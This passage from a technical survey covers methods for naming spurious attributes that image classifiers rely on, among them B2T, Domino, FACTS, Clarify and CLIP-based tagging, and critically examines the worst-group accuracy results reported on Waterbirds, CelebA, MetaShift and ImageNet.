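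An experiment in the appendix of the B2T paper gives a better comparison because it tests all three kinds of training on the same data. Kim and colleagues used MetaShift, in which cats mostly appear indoors and dogs outdoors. B2T found the words "street" and "parked" for the misclassified cats, and "room" and "sleeping" for the misclassified dogs. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for a version with two classes and one with ten. A lower $p$ means the minority groups are rarer.

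| | Ordinary training | B2T's groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, $p$ = 12% | 50.00 | 74.54 | 77.78 |
| 2 classes, $p$ = 6% | 47.92 | 69.91 | 70.60 |
| 2 classes, $p$ = 1% | 37.50 | 51.62 | 52.55 |
| 10 classes, $p$ = 12% | 68.58 | 70.08 | 68.75 |
| 10 classes, $p$ = 6% | 67.01 | 69.33 | 70.66 |
| 10 classes, $p$ = 1% | 63.19 | 65.16 | 66.32 |

True labels give better results in five of the six settings, and their average advantage over all six is one point. With two classes, B2T's groups achieve between 88% and 97% of the gain that true labels give over ordinary training. With ten classes, even true labels give little gain. The table reports no spreads, so B2T's one better result and its smaller losses may be due to chance. Together with the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, the table suggests that using B2T's labels instead of true ones lowers worst-group accuracy by about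 a point when the attribute is easy to name, and that B2T's labels don't improve on true labels.

Kim and colleagues also argue that a meaningless keyword does no harm, because it splits the images at random. When they added "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.0%. This is a mild test, because "face" has a score of −0.28 and would not have passed the threshold, and because a keyword tied to the wrong attribute would split the images systematically.

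### Finding the group before naming it

B2T needs the right word for a group before it can form the group, whereas Domino and FACTS form groups first and then describe them in words. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods and compares them with B2T.

Domino combines each image's CLIP vector with its true class and the network's predicted class. It then fits a mixture model, which gives each image a probability of belonging to each of several clusters. Since the predictions are part of the input, a cluster (usually called a "slice") tends to contain images that look alike and that the network gets wrong in the same way. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains that Domino retrieves text close to the slice in CLIP's space only after this clustering.

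FACTS adds a first step, training a model with a strong penalty on large parameters, which pushes the model to rely even more heavily on the shortcut. It then clusters the images. The same effect was a problem for Sagawa and colleagues when they added a strong penalty to ordinary training, but it helps FACTS because a model that depends almost entirely on the background makes errors that identify the minority images more clearly.

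With either method, cluster membership already works as a tag, so a bad name doesn't change the groups, and a developer could retrain on the slices without naming them. But a slice may not correspond to anything a person can name. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that such slices are often incoherent because the underlying vectors mix many properties of an image. A slice might combine forest backgrounds with brown feathers, for example. Kim and colleagues add that Domino picks its names from a fixed vocabulary, so it can name only attributes that somebody thought to list.

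Marani and colleagues took the ten images that each method ranked highest for a slice and counted how many belonged there. The table gives the average percentage. NICO++ is a dataset of objects in several contexts, and the range covers three versions of it.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90 | 87 | 24 |
| B2T | 92 | 64 | – |
| FACTS | 100 | 100 | 55–61 |

On CelebA, Domino scores well above B2T, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found with their ROC curves. The ROC curves cover the whole ranking, while the scores here cover only its top ten images, which are little evidence of the purity of a group of a thousand. B2T has no result on NICO++ because it finds only the dominant attribute for each class. The other two methods score low on that dataset, which shows how much harder discovery becomes with more classes and contexts. Marani and colleagues did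 not retrain on slices from Domino or FACTS, so their work does not show whether the perfect scores of FACTS would lead to higher worst-group accuracy.

### Captioning only what the classifier used

A captioner describes everything in a picture, including things that had no influence on the prediction. Marani and colleagues try to remove those things first. They use Grad-CAM, which estimates from a network's gradients which regions of an image contributed most to its prediction. They blank out the regions that score below a threshold and give the rest to the captioner, or to CLIP for Domino and FACTS.

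This makes sense only if the important regions contain the spurious attribute. To check, Marani and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline the hair and the face in CelebA images and measured how much each overlapped with the Grad-CAM regions. For images affected by the shortcut, the overlap with the face was larger, even though the network's task was to recognise hair colour. Masking raised B2T's top-ten precision from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA.

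Their group DRO results on CelebA are less impressive than they first appear. Worst-group accuracy was 87.8% with ordinary B2T groups, 91.0% with groups from masked captions and 88.4% with true groups. They also report an improvement on Waterbirds. But they give no spreads, and the 3.2-point gain from masking on CelebA corresponds to about six of the 180 blond men. B2T's result was also 2.6 points lower in this repetition than the 90.4% that Kim and colleagues reported, a difference nearly as large as the gain credited to masking.

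Masking's large benefit on CelebA is also hard to explain, since ordinary B2T already finds "man" there. If both versions use CLIP to identify images of men, their groups should be almost identical. The gap would then have to come from additional keywords or the training runs.

A second experiment has the same problem. It adds the keywords to CLIP's prompts ("a landbird in the forest") and uses CLIP to classify the images, without retraining. On Waterbirds, Marani and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% with B2T's keywords and 63.1% with keywords from masked images. Kim and colleagues had reported 61.7% with B2T's keywords, and compared with that figure, the gain from masking would be 1.4 points. On CelebA, the masked version reaches 78.2%, below the 80.0% in the original B2T paper.

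Masking can isolate a face or a forest, but Marani and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss attributes spread over the whole image, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner.

### Attributes proposed by language models

A developer can ask a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, why a classifier failed, instead of counting words in captions. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, report how often the answers are right. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images, all of which GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had answered wrongly. They then asked GPT-4o whether a spurious attribute caused each error and, if so, which one.

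GPT-4o proposed an attribute for each of 1,717 errors. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these proposals (11%), correcting the attribute where necessary. For each accepted proposal, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the attribute and ten without it. They kept the proposal if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the attribute. This left 124 proposals, or 7% of the original 1,717.

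Even this last filter is lenient. A model that answers correctly half the time regardless of the attribute would show a gap of three or more images by chance in about 13% of cases, and each proposal could pass on any of three models. However, GPT-4o had to explain isolated errors on unrelated questions. It would recognise a pattern much more easily in sixty-five misclassified waterbirds, most of them in forests. The low acceptance rate is a reason to show a language model many failures at once and to test its proposals, but it doesn't predict how often the language model would be wrong about a classifier with one strong shortcut.

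Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned vision-language models on the synthetic images that contain spurious attributes, without using groups. The accuracy of one Qwen model on questions with unfamiliar spurious attributes rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%.

Other systems test hypotheses during the search. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an agent proposes an attribute that a model may rely on, tests the idea and revises it over several rounds. The benchmark consists of 130 object-recognition models with deliberately injected dependencies of 18 types, so the correct answer is known for each model. Revision consistently improved the agent's performance.

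Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier-to-Bias*, dispense with labelled failures altogether. A language model receives only a description of the task and its classes, and lists attributes that might matter. For a birdhouse, these include its shape and whether it stands in a garden or near a door. The language model turns each combination into a caption, a retrieval system finds matching images in a large database, and the classifier's accuracy on them gives a score for every attribute value:

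$$\phi_{y,i,j} = A_y(b_{i,j}) - \frac{1}{n_i - 1}\sum_{k \neq j} A_y(b_{i,k})$$

Here $A_y(b_{i,j})$ is the accuracy on images of class $y$ that show value $j$ of attribute $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of values. A strongly negative score marks a value on which the classifier does badly. Guimard and colleagues report better detection than B2T on CelebA and ImageNet, although B2T has the advantage of labelled images. Their method depends on the retrieval system finding the right images and on the language model proposing the right attribute without access to the classifier's errors. They do not retrain the classifier.

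Two systems use the proposed failure descriptions to repair a model, but neither reweights inferred groups. *GH-ESD* (2025) works on object detectors, which locate and classify objects. A language model generates possible failure patterns, and a vision-language model checks them against image regions. Repairing the detector based on the confirmed patterns improved detection.

The other is the work of Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image, and a statistical rule picks one for each class. A keyword qualifies if the class is more common among images with the keyword than in the whole dataset. Among those that qualify, the rule takes the one with the highest mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class:

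$$\text{MI}(Z_c; W_a) = H(Z_c) - H(Z_c \mid W_a)$$

Here $Z_c$ records whether an image belongs to class $c$, $W_a$ records whether it has keyword $a$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On the standard Waterbirds training set, a perfectly accurate "water" tag would lower the uncertainty about the class from 0.78 to 0.24 bits. A keyword that fits only one image would barely lower it. In an experiment classifying faces as young or old, with gender as the spurious attribute, the first condition alone selected "snacks" and "brazil". With both conditions, the rule selected "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones. On Waterbirds, it selected "water" and "forest".

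Unlike B2T, this rule does not require a first classifier or its errors, so it finds attributes that predict the class whether or not a network relies on them. It could also select a genuine feature of the class, such as webbed feet, because Seo and colleagues exclude only the class name.

They then use an image-editing model to create the missing combinations, for example by giving a waterbird a forest background, and train on the original and edited images together. They tested this on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images in the training set, so reweighting by group had none to upweight. Accuracy on the minority combinations rose from 21.7% to 58.3%, while accuracy on the common ones fell from 95.1% to 91.5%. Another method, which reweights individual images by their loss, reached 63.1% on the minority combinations but only 48.4% on the common ones. These networks all started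 from random parameters, so the figures aren't comparable with the group DRO results for pretrained networks.

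## Descriptions written by people

B2T still relies on someone to turn its keywords into a usable description. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) skip the keywords and ask a person to write the description after looking at the classifier's failures. Their system then tags the training images and retrains the classifier automatically. They tested it with 26 people who needed no knowledge of machine learning, so their results also show how much the outcome depends on who writes the description.

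### From failed images to a phrase

The user sees validation images of a single class, with the correctly classified ones on the left and the misclassified ones on the right. In Lee and colleagues' running example, a classifier should tell squares from ovals but relies on colour. On the page for squares, the squares on the left are blue and those on the right are red. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it", here with "red".

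Clarify then computes the CLIP similarity between the phrase $T$ and each image, and shows the user which images lie above a threshold $\tau$. It also gives the phrase an Error Score:

$$\text{Error Score}(T) = 2\left(\max_{\tau}\,\text{Acc}_\tau - 0.5\right)$$

$\text{Acc}_\tau$ is the average of the share of failures above the threshold and the share of correctly classified images at or below it. If 80% of the failures and 30% of the correctly classified images lie above the best threshold, $\text{Acc}_\tau$ is 0.75 and the score is 0.5. A phrase that separates the two sets perfectly scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0.

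The display helps the user tell a wrong guess about the failures from a tagging problem. If the images above the threshold aren't red, the problem is the wording or CLIP, and "crimson" or "red square" may work better. If they are red but the score is low, colour doesn't explain the failures.

### Splitting one class in two

The finished annotation consists of a class $c$, a phrase $T$ and a threshold $\tau$. The user can choose the threshold after inspecting some images, or let Clarify take the one with the highest Error Score. Clarify applies the annotation to the training images of class $c$ and divides them into two subsets:

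$$D_{>} = \{x_i : \text{sim}(x_i, T) > \tau\}, \qquad D_{\le} = \{x_i : \text{sim}(x_i, T) \le \tau\}$$

It then fits a new final layer on top of frozen CLIP features by minimising the larger of the two average losses:

$$\min_\theta \max\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta, D_{>}),\; \mathcal{L}(\theta, D_{\le})\right)$$

This is group DRO with two groups. A classifier could minimise the loss as written by assigning every image to class $c$, so the actual training must also involve the other classes.

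The loss treats the two subsets alike, so the phrase can describe either the failures or the successes. "Water" is the wrong completion for misclassified waterbirds, but it divides the class in much the same way as "land". An annotation also divides only one class, so splitting the waterbirds by background doesn't separate the 184 landbirds on water from the other landbirds.

### The user study

Lee and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for online studies. All lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had some programming experience. After a brief tutorial, they described failures in the class with the highest error rate, first in one dataset and then in the other. This took 2.7 minutes per dataset on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

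For comparison, Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully. At that pace, labelling the background of every Waterbirds training image would take about three and a half hours, and labelling gender in every CelebA training image would take about 119 hours.

The table shows test accuracy in percent, written as worst-group/average. All rows use the same frozen CLIP ResNet-50, so the figures aren't comparable with those for fully retrained networks.

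| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4 / 96.0 | 31.1 / 95.4 |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 48.6 / 95.2 | 65.8 / 93.4 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 / 84.1 | 83.7 / 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 / 90.7 | 88.8 / 92.9 |
| Clarify, an author of the study | 75.7 / 83.8 | 89.1 / 92.1 |
| Last-layer retraining, true groups | 78.7 / 90.8 | 90.6 / 91.9 |
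| Group DRO, true groups | 81.3 / 88.1 | 89.2 / 91.8 |

On CelebA, the average participant's description achieved 91% of the gain that group DRO with true labels made over ordinary training. However, balancing the two classes, which requires no description, accounts for about two-thirds of the participants' gain. On Waterbirds, the average description achieved only 36% of the gain from true labels. Average accuracy also fell by 12 points, possibly because the annotation adds weight to waterbirds without protecting any group of landbirds.

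Retraining with the best participant's phrase gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on Waterbirds. But this is the best result from dozens of phrases, and if waterbirds on land are the worst group, the lead is about eight of that group's 642 test images.

With a larger CLIP network, ViT-L/14, descriptions helped less on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 79.5% with ordinary training, 81.8% with an author's description and 88.5% with group DRO. Lee and colleagues also compare the 81.8% with RoboShot, which reached 45.2%. RoboShot uses a language model to improve CLIP's prompts, without training on the task. Most of the difference must come from the labelled training images, since ordinary training on the same features already reached 79.5%.

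The appendix includes results for Contrastive Adapter, which trains a small additional network on CLIP's features without group labels for the training images. With the ResNet-50 features, it reached 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, both higher than the best participant's results. Lee and colleagues took these figures from the paper that introduced the method.

### The size of the average gain

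Lee and colleagues report that Clarify improved worst-group accuracy by 17.1% on average over the two datasets. An earlier abstract of the same work, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, gives 7.3%. Neither figure has a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline makes a large difference. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the average participant's results and several baselines.

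| Baseline | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, figures from earlier work | 61.9 | 71.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training, run for the study | 6.4 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Training on the class with the highest loss | 13.9 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| CLIP with class names as prompts, no training | 33.2 | 9.7 | 21.5 |
| CLIP with group names as prompts, no training | 13.9 | 12.9 | 13.4 |

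No row gives 17.1. The gains over the strongest of these baselines on each dataset are 6.4 and 9.7 points, about 8 on average, which is close to the figure in the earlier abstract.

Even this probably overstates what a developer without group labels would achieve. Each participant wrote several phrases, and the averages include only the one that led to the highest worst-group accuracy. Choosing that phrase requires true group labels. A developer without them would have to rely on the Error Score, which often favours a different phrase. On CelebA, "men" or "males" appears more than ten times among the phrases with the highest Error Scores, but only four of the 26 phrases with the highest worst-group accuracy mention men. The others include "glasses", "smiles", "buns" and "white backgrounds".

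These phrases don't name gender, and it is unclear why they worked best. They may correlate with gender, or almost any split of the blond class may help because splitting it puts more weight on blond people. Either way, high worst-group accuracy on CelebA is weak evidence that the participant understood the failure.

### Why some descriptions fail

Results varied much more between participants on Waterbirds (standard deviation 9.0 points) than on CelebA (3.1 points). If the Waterbirds results follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of participants did worse than ordinary training, even with their best phrase. On both datasets, the participants' average differed significantly from the baselines in statistical tests, but the average is a poor guide to what a single user can expect.

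About 16 of the 26 best phrases for Waterbirds are about land or vegetation, such as "forest", "grass", "leaves" and "dark backgrounds and tall trees". One participant's best phrase was "no water", which might work even if CLIP ignores the "no", because a split based on water would separate the same images.

The published list also includes phrases that name the class or a part of every example, such as "birds", "waterfowl" and "wings" for Waterbirds, or "hair" and "golden hair" for CelebA. These phrases can't distinguish the failures from the successes unless CLIP happens to detect the named feature more clearly in one set. Lee and colleagues also received feedback as generic as "the model is wrong", which names no feature for the tagger to detect.

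Other phrases name conspicuous things with no obvious connection to the failure: "people" and "flowers" for Waterbirds, and "hats", "signs" and "letters" for CelebA. Lee and colleagues observed that some users found only visually salient errors of this kind. One participant suggested that the bird images had "been generated by ai", perhaps because the birds are pasted in. This is a reasonable observation, but it applies to every image in the dataset.

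Participants also had trouble choosing a level of detail. One was unsure how many criteria a description could combine, and the entries range from "trees" to "very dark backgrounds and a lot of trees". The longer phrase may describe the failures more accurately, but a single CLIP similarity score then has to cover two properties.

On CelebA, several participants noticed that the classifier often failed on "bleach blonds" and people with "darker blonde" hair. Lee and colleagues present these as newly discovered spurious correlations. The failures may well be real, but hair shade is part of what defines the class, so it isn't a spurious attribute in the usual sense. Some of these images may also be borderline cases that annotators would disagree on, so giving them extra weight carries the same risk as it did for ImageNet's mislabelled bees.

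### Thirty-one descriptions for ImageNet

Waterbirds and CelebA have known spurious attributes, so Lee and colleagues also looked for unknown ones in ImageNet. They excluded classes with an accuracy below 20% or above 80%, which have too few successes or too few failures to compare. They then used a captioner and a keyword extractor to generate up to 50 keywords for each remaining class. The 100 classes whose keywords had the highest Error Scores went to an author of the study, who wrote the descriptions and could see the top ten keywords for each class.

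The result was 31 descriptions, each dividing a class into an easy and a hard split. The description for "sliding door" is "car". The classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but failed on every one that belonged to a car. Other descriptions include "sand" for sidewinder (a snake) and "coral reef" for flatworm. Retraining with all 31 raised average accuracy on the hard splits from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

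Some of the descriptions name a type of the labeled object rather than something around it, such as "tea cup" for cup or "black minivan" for minivan. A few may point to ambiguous labels. For example, the description for mouse is "desk and laptop", and a classifier that predicts "laptop" for such an image may be correctly naming another object in it.

Three features of the experiment weaken the result. The author who wrote the descriptions knew the method well, so an ordinary user might not achieve the same gain. These attributes also have no independent group labels. The same phrases and CLIP similarity that set the training weights also defined the hard splits in the evaluation. If CLIP gives high "car" scores to images without cars, retraining can improve accuracy on those images, and the improvement will appear in the evaluation as a gain on images with cars.

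The third problem is that Lee and colleagues wrote the descriptions while looking at the same validation images they later used to measure accuracy. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a threshold chosen to separate failures from successes will put some failures in the hard split by chance. A retrained classifier may get some of those right even if the description is useless.

The original classifier did worse on the hard split in all 31 classes on the validation set and in 25 of them on a second test set, ImageNet-V2. Most of the descriptions therefore seem to match real weaknesses in the classifier, although these results don't measure the benefit of retraining.

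### The comparison with automatic keywords

Lee and colleagues tested whether the human was necessary by running B2T on the same 31 classes and using its highest-scoring keyword for each. Accuracy on the resulting hard splits was 45.2% before retraining and 44.3% after. The human description was never B2T's top keyword and was among its top ten for only five classes.

Some of the automatic keywords were poor. For bighorn, a wild sheep, the top keyword was "goat", which is close to the class. For spotlight it was "street lamp", which came from the caption of a single image. Groups this small are a particular risk when each class has 50 images.

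But Kim and colleagues did not recommend using B2T without human review, and their threshold of 1.0 would have excluded the top keywords for academic gown ("person", 0.51) and loupe ("black", 0.01). The two methods were also tested on different hard splits, each defined by the method's own phrases. A fairer comparison would score both retrained classifiers on the same images, with people labelling the attributes.

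The experiment shows that taking the top keyword without review works poorly on ImageNet. It is less informative about people working without automatic help, because the author who wrote the descriptions had seen suggested keywords. Lee and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches.

### Correcting a model without describing the failure

People can also correct a model by stating the right answer. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) lets developers write rules for text classifiers, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". The model judges whether a rule applies to an input and then uses it to make the prediction, so the rule doesn't set any training weights. One to seven rules raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on different subsets of a sentiment dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning needed as many as 100 labelled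 examples to match a small set of rules. Writing such a rule requires knowing the correct answer for every input it covers, whereas a Clarify user only has to notice what the failures have in common.

In the closest later studies, people judge material that a model has produced. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees an image beside an altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data. This avoids wording errors, but the work grows with the number of image pairs. The experiments include a control that accepts and rejects images at random, which helps separate the effect of human judgement from that of extra training images.

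*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) comes closer to Clarify because its users' judgements set training weights. Its classifiers first score an image for concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and then predict the class from those scores. Six computer science students marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. The concepts were words in one type of classifier, Post-hoc CBM, and sets of similar image patches in the other, PIP-Net.

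The classifier's own scores for the marked concepts then serve as the tags. Enouen and Galhotra shuffle the class labels to create a second dataset in which class and concepts are unrelated, and train a model to estimate the probability $\eta$ that an example comes from the shuffled data. The weight for example $i$, with class $y_i$ and concept scores $v_i$, is:

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

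If the estimate is perfect, this weight equals the one that Ionescu and colleagues used for discrete groups. It works with continuous scores, so it needs no threshold. The full method, CBDebug, also blends images of the marked concepts into low-weight examples, for instance by adding bamboo to a waterbird on water. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| | Original | Reweighting only | CBDebug |
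|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds, students | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 79.4 ± 4.3 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift, students | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds, students | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 51.9 ± 16.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 58.3 ± 6.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift, students | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 87.5 ± 2.8 |

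Reweighting matters because deleting the marked concepts alone can lower worst-group accuracy. With Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group fell from 25.8% to 13.9%, probably because the classifier had learned few other useful concepts. The largest gains from reweighting also come from this weak starting point and vary widely between runs.

The students had an easier task than Clarify's participants because Enouen and Galhotra had deliberately included potentially spurious words in the concept list, so the students only had to recognise them. Even so, pairs of students who reviewed the same word-based classifier agreed on only 51.4% of their choices for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift. With image patches, agreement was 97.9% and 82.4%. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, marked more words than the students did and achieved similar results, given the large spreads.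 A person may therefore not be necessary, at least for recognising an irrelevant concept in a list.

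## Tagging images with a vision-language model

Once the spurious attribute has been named, the developer needs its value for every training image. A vision-language model can supply this value by choosing which of several texts best matches the image, measuring how well the image fits a single phrase, or describing the image.

### Choosing the nearest text

The developer writes one text for each value of the attribute. For Waterbirds, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, use "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". CLIP turns the image into a vector $v$ and the texts into vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$, and a softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

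$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s\,\cos(v, w_j))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s\,\cos(v, w_k))}$$

The constant $s$ controls how strongly the probabilities react to differences in similarity. The image gets the tag of the most probable text.

Take a gull on a bamboo background, and suppose its similarity is 0.27 to the forest text and 0.25 to the water text. With $s = 30$, the exponents are 8.1 and 7.5, which gives probabilities of 65% and 35%. The tag is "land", and since the class label is already "waterbird", the image joins the inferred group of waterbirds on land. With $s = 100$ the probability of "land" would be 88%, but the tag would be the same. The scale therefore matters only to methods that train on the probabilities themselves. (Jiang and colleagues' formula divides the cosines by 30. With two texts, that would keep every probability between 48% and 52%, so they presumably multiply.)

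The margin in this example is small. If the gull itself raised the similarity to the water text by 0.03, the probability of "land" would drop to 43% and the image would move to the large group of waterbirds on water.

With two texts, only the difference between their vectors affects the tag. If all vectors have length one, the image gets the tag "land" when

$$v \cdot (w_{\text{land}} - w_{\text{water}}) > 0$$

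Wording that the two texts share, such as "a photo of a bird", mostly cancels out. Replacing "in a forest" with "not on water" would therefore be risky, because only the word "not" would distinguish the texts. CLIP was trained on captions, which seldom mention what a picture lacks, so the remaining difference may have little to do with the background. Images with either background could then be tagged incorrectly.

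*A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) uses this kind of contrast for the 40 attributes in CelebA, pairing "a photo of a person with [attribute]" and "a photo of a person without [attribute]". A program can generate these pairs, except for "No Beard", which needs wording written by hand. The paper also suggests tagging with several templates and combining the results, so that the tags depend less on any one wording.

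Contrasting two positive phrases has a different weakness, which is that every image gets one of the two tags even if neither fits well. For example, an image of a bird on a lawn is tagged either "in a forest" or "on water".

### One phrase and a threshold

In the second procedure, used in Clarify, an image gets the tag if $\cos(v, w_T)$, its similarity to a single phrase $T$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. This requires no opposite phrase, but the developer has to choose $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ tags more of the images that show the attribute, but also more that don't. Suppose the similarity to "a bird in a forest" follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, centred on 0.26 for land backgrounds and 0.22 for water backgrounds. The table shows how the 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set would be tagged.

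| Threshold | Waterbirds on land found | Waterbirds on water wrongly included | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 55 | 528 | 9% |
| 0.24 | 47 | 168 | 22% |
| 0.26 | 28 | 24 | 54% |

The middle threshold gives both backgrounds the same error rate, 16%. It would maximise an average accuracy like the one in Clarify's Error Score, but more than three-quarters of the images in the resulting group would not belong there. To get a group in which even half the images belong, the developer has to leave out half of the images that should be in it.

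Choosing the nearer of two texts also applies a threshold to the image's similarity to the first text, but the threshold is the image's similarity to the second text, so it varies from image to image. This helps if some images are similar to almost any text about birds. The developer can also be stricter, for example by tagging an image as "land" only if the probability is at least 90%. With $s = 30$, the image's similarity to the forest text would then have to exceed its similarity to the other text by at least 0.073, more than three times the difference in the gull example.

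### Captions and questions

The third procedure takes tags from generated captions. In *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) use a captioning model to write a short sentence about each image, extract the nouns and adjectives, and discard words that occur fewer than ten times. Each remaining word is an attribute, and an image has that attribute if its caption contains the word. Captioning the training and validation images took 9.7 minutes for Waterbirds and 4.6 hours for CelebA on one graphics card.

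On Waterbirds this gave 144 different words but only about 4.3 per image. Such short captions leave out much of what an image shows, so a caption without "water" is weak evidence that the background is land. Captions can also contain wrong words, such as "christmas tree" for CelebA faces in front of reddish backgrounds and "phone" for people holding a hand near their face. Zheng and colleagues point out that these images still have something in common, so the wrong word can mark a useful group. But it would mislead anyone who read it as a description.

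A developer can instead get an explicit answer for every image by asking a multimodal language model a yes/no question, such as "Is the background of this photo land?" But the model may infer the answer from an object that usually accompanies the attribute. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that calls the weather rainy because of an umbrella, although the sun is visible. Similarly, a gull could plausibly lead a model to report a water background when the photo shows land. Yang and colleagues' benchmark consists of questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, so it doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary tagging.

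### Tag accuracy in each group

Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP's tags with the true attribute values and reported the accuracy for the group with the most errors. They also tested two ways of guessing the attribute without words, one that clusters the image features and one that treats the images a first classifier gets wrong as the minority images. All figures are percentages.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
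|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP tags, ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 97.1 | 85.3 |
| CLIP tags, ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 95.8 | 84.9 |
| Clusters, ViT-L/14 | 17.9 | 62.4 | 13.3 |
| Clusters, ResNet-50 | 57.1 | 95.5 | 16.8 |
| First classifier's mistakes, ViT-L/14 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 40.3 |
| First classifier's mistakes, ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |

On CelebA, the larger CLIP network tags gender correctly for at least 97.1% of the images in every group, so hair colour can have little influence on the tags. Even so, if 2.9% of the 22,880 blond women in the training set were tagged "man", those women would make up about a third of the inferred group of blond men.

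High accuracy on one dataset doesn't guarantee it on another, even for the same attribute. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) found that a person's sex was difficult to predict from CLIP's features on the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 photographs.

### Does the bird influence the background tag?

A waterbird on land might get the tag "water" because CLIP associates the bird with water. These errors would be especially harmful because they would remove images from the minority group.

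The figures from Jiang and colleagues suggest that this isn't the main problem. They don't name the worst group, but the four Waterbirds results for the methods without words exactly match 10, 32, 9 and 3 correct tags out of 56, so they almost certainly describe the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. CLIP's 72.0% and 68.1% don't correspond to any whole number of images out of 56, or out of the 184 landbirds on water. If they come from the same training set, CLIP's worst group must be a majority group, either waterbirds on water or landbirds on land.

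When the bird and the background agree, any influence the bird has on CLIP's background tags should make them more accurate. If waterbirds on water have the highest tagging error rate, for example, CLIP recognises water behind landbirds at least as reliably as behind waterbirds. The bird may still influence the tags, but that can't explain why this group has the highest error rate. Results from one dataset don't support a general rule about which group a tagger will tag least accurately.

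Errors in a majority group, by contrast, add images to an inferred minority group where they don't belong. At 72.0% accuracy, about 300 waterbirds on water or 980 landbirds on land would be misplaced this way, and in either case true members would make up at most 16% of the inferred group.

Part of the problem may be that the two texts put the boundary in the wrong place. In the B2T paper, CLIP's similarities ranked minority images almost perfectly, but a good ranking can still produce many errors if the cut-off is wrong. Dehdashtian and colleagues' analysis also suggests that the image features contain more information than the prompts extract. By their measures of statistical dependence, ResNet-50 features carry more information about the Waterbirds background than ViT-L/14 features do, yet ResNet-50's tags were less accurate in Jiang and colleagues' test.

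A developer could measure the bird's influence on the tags directly by tagging the Waterbirds backgrounds before and after pasting in the birds. This isn't possible with ordinary photographs, but the developer can check a sample by hand and compare the error rates of the two classes on the same kind of background.

### Debiased prompt tuning

Jiang and colleagues use their tags to adapt CLIP itself as the classifier. They use prompt tuning, which keeps both encoders fixed and trains only a few vectors that replace words such as "a photo of a" before each class name. With ordinary training, the prompt-tuned model can learn the same shortcuts as any other classifier.

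Their method, debiased prompt tuning, combines each tag with the class label and weights the resulting groups. For a group with $N_g$ images, to which the classifier assigns an average probability $\bar{p}_g$ for the correct class, the weight is

$$\hat{w}_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1 - \bar{p}_g)\right]$$

Setting $\eta = 0$ gives inverse-frequency weighting. With $\eta = 5$, a group with an average probability of 0.5 gets 7.4 times as much total weight as one with 0.9. Jiang and colleagues then rescale the weights so that every class has the same total, and update them gradually during training.

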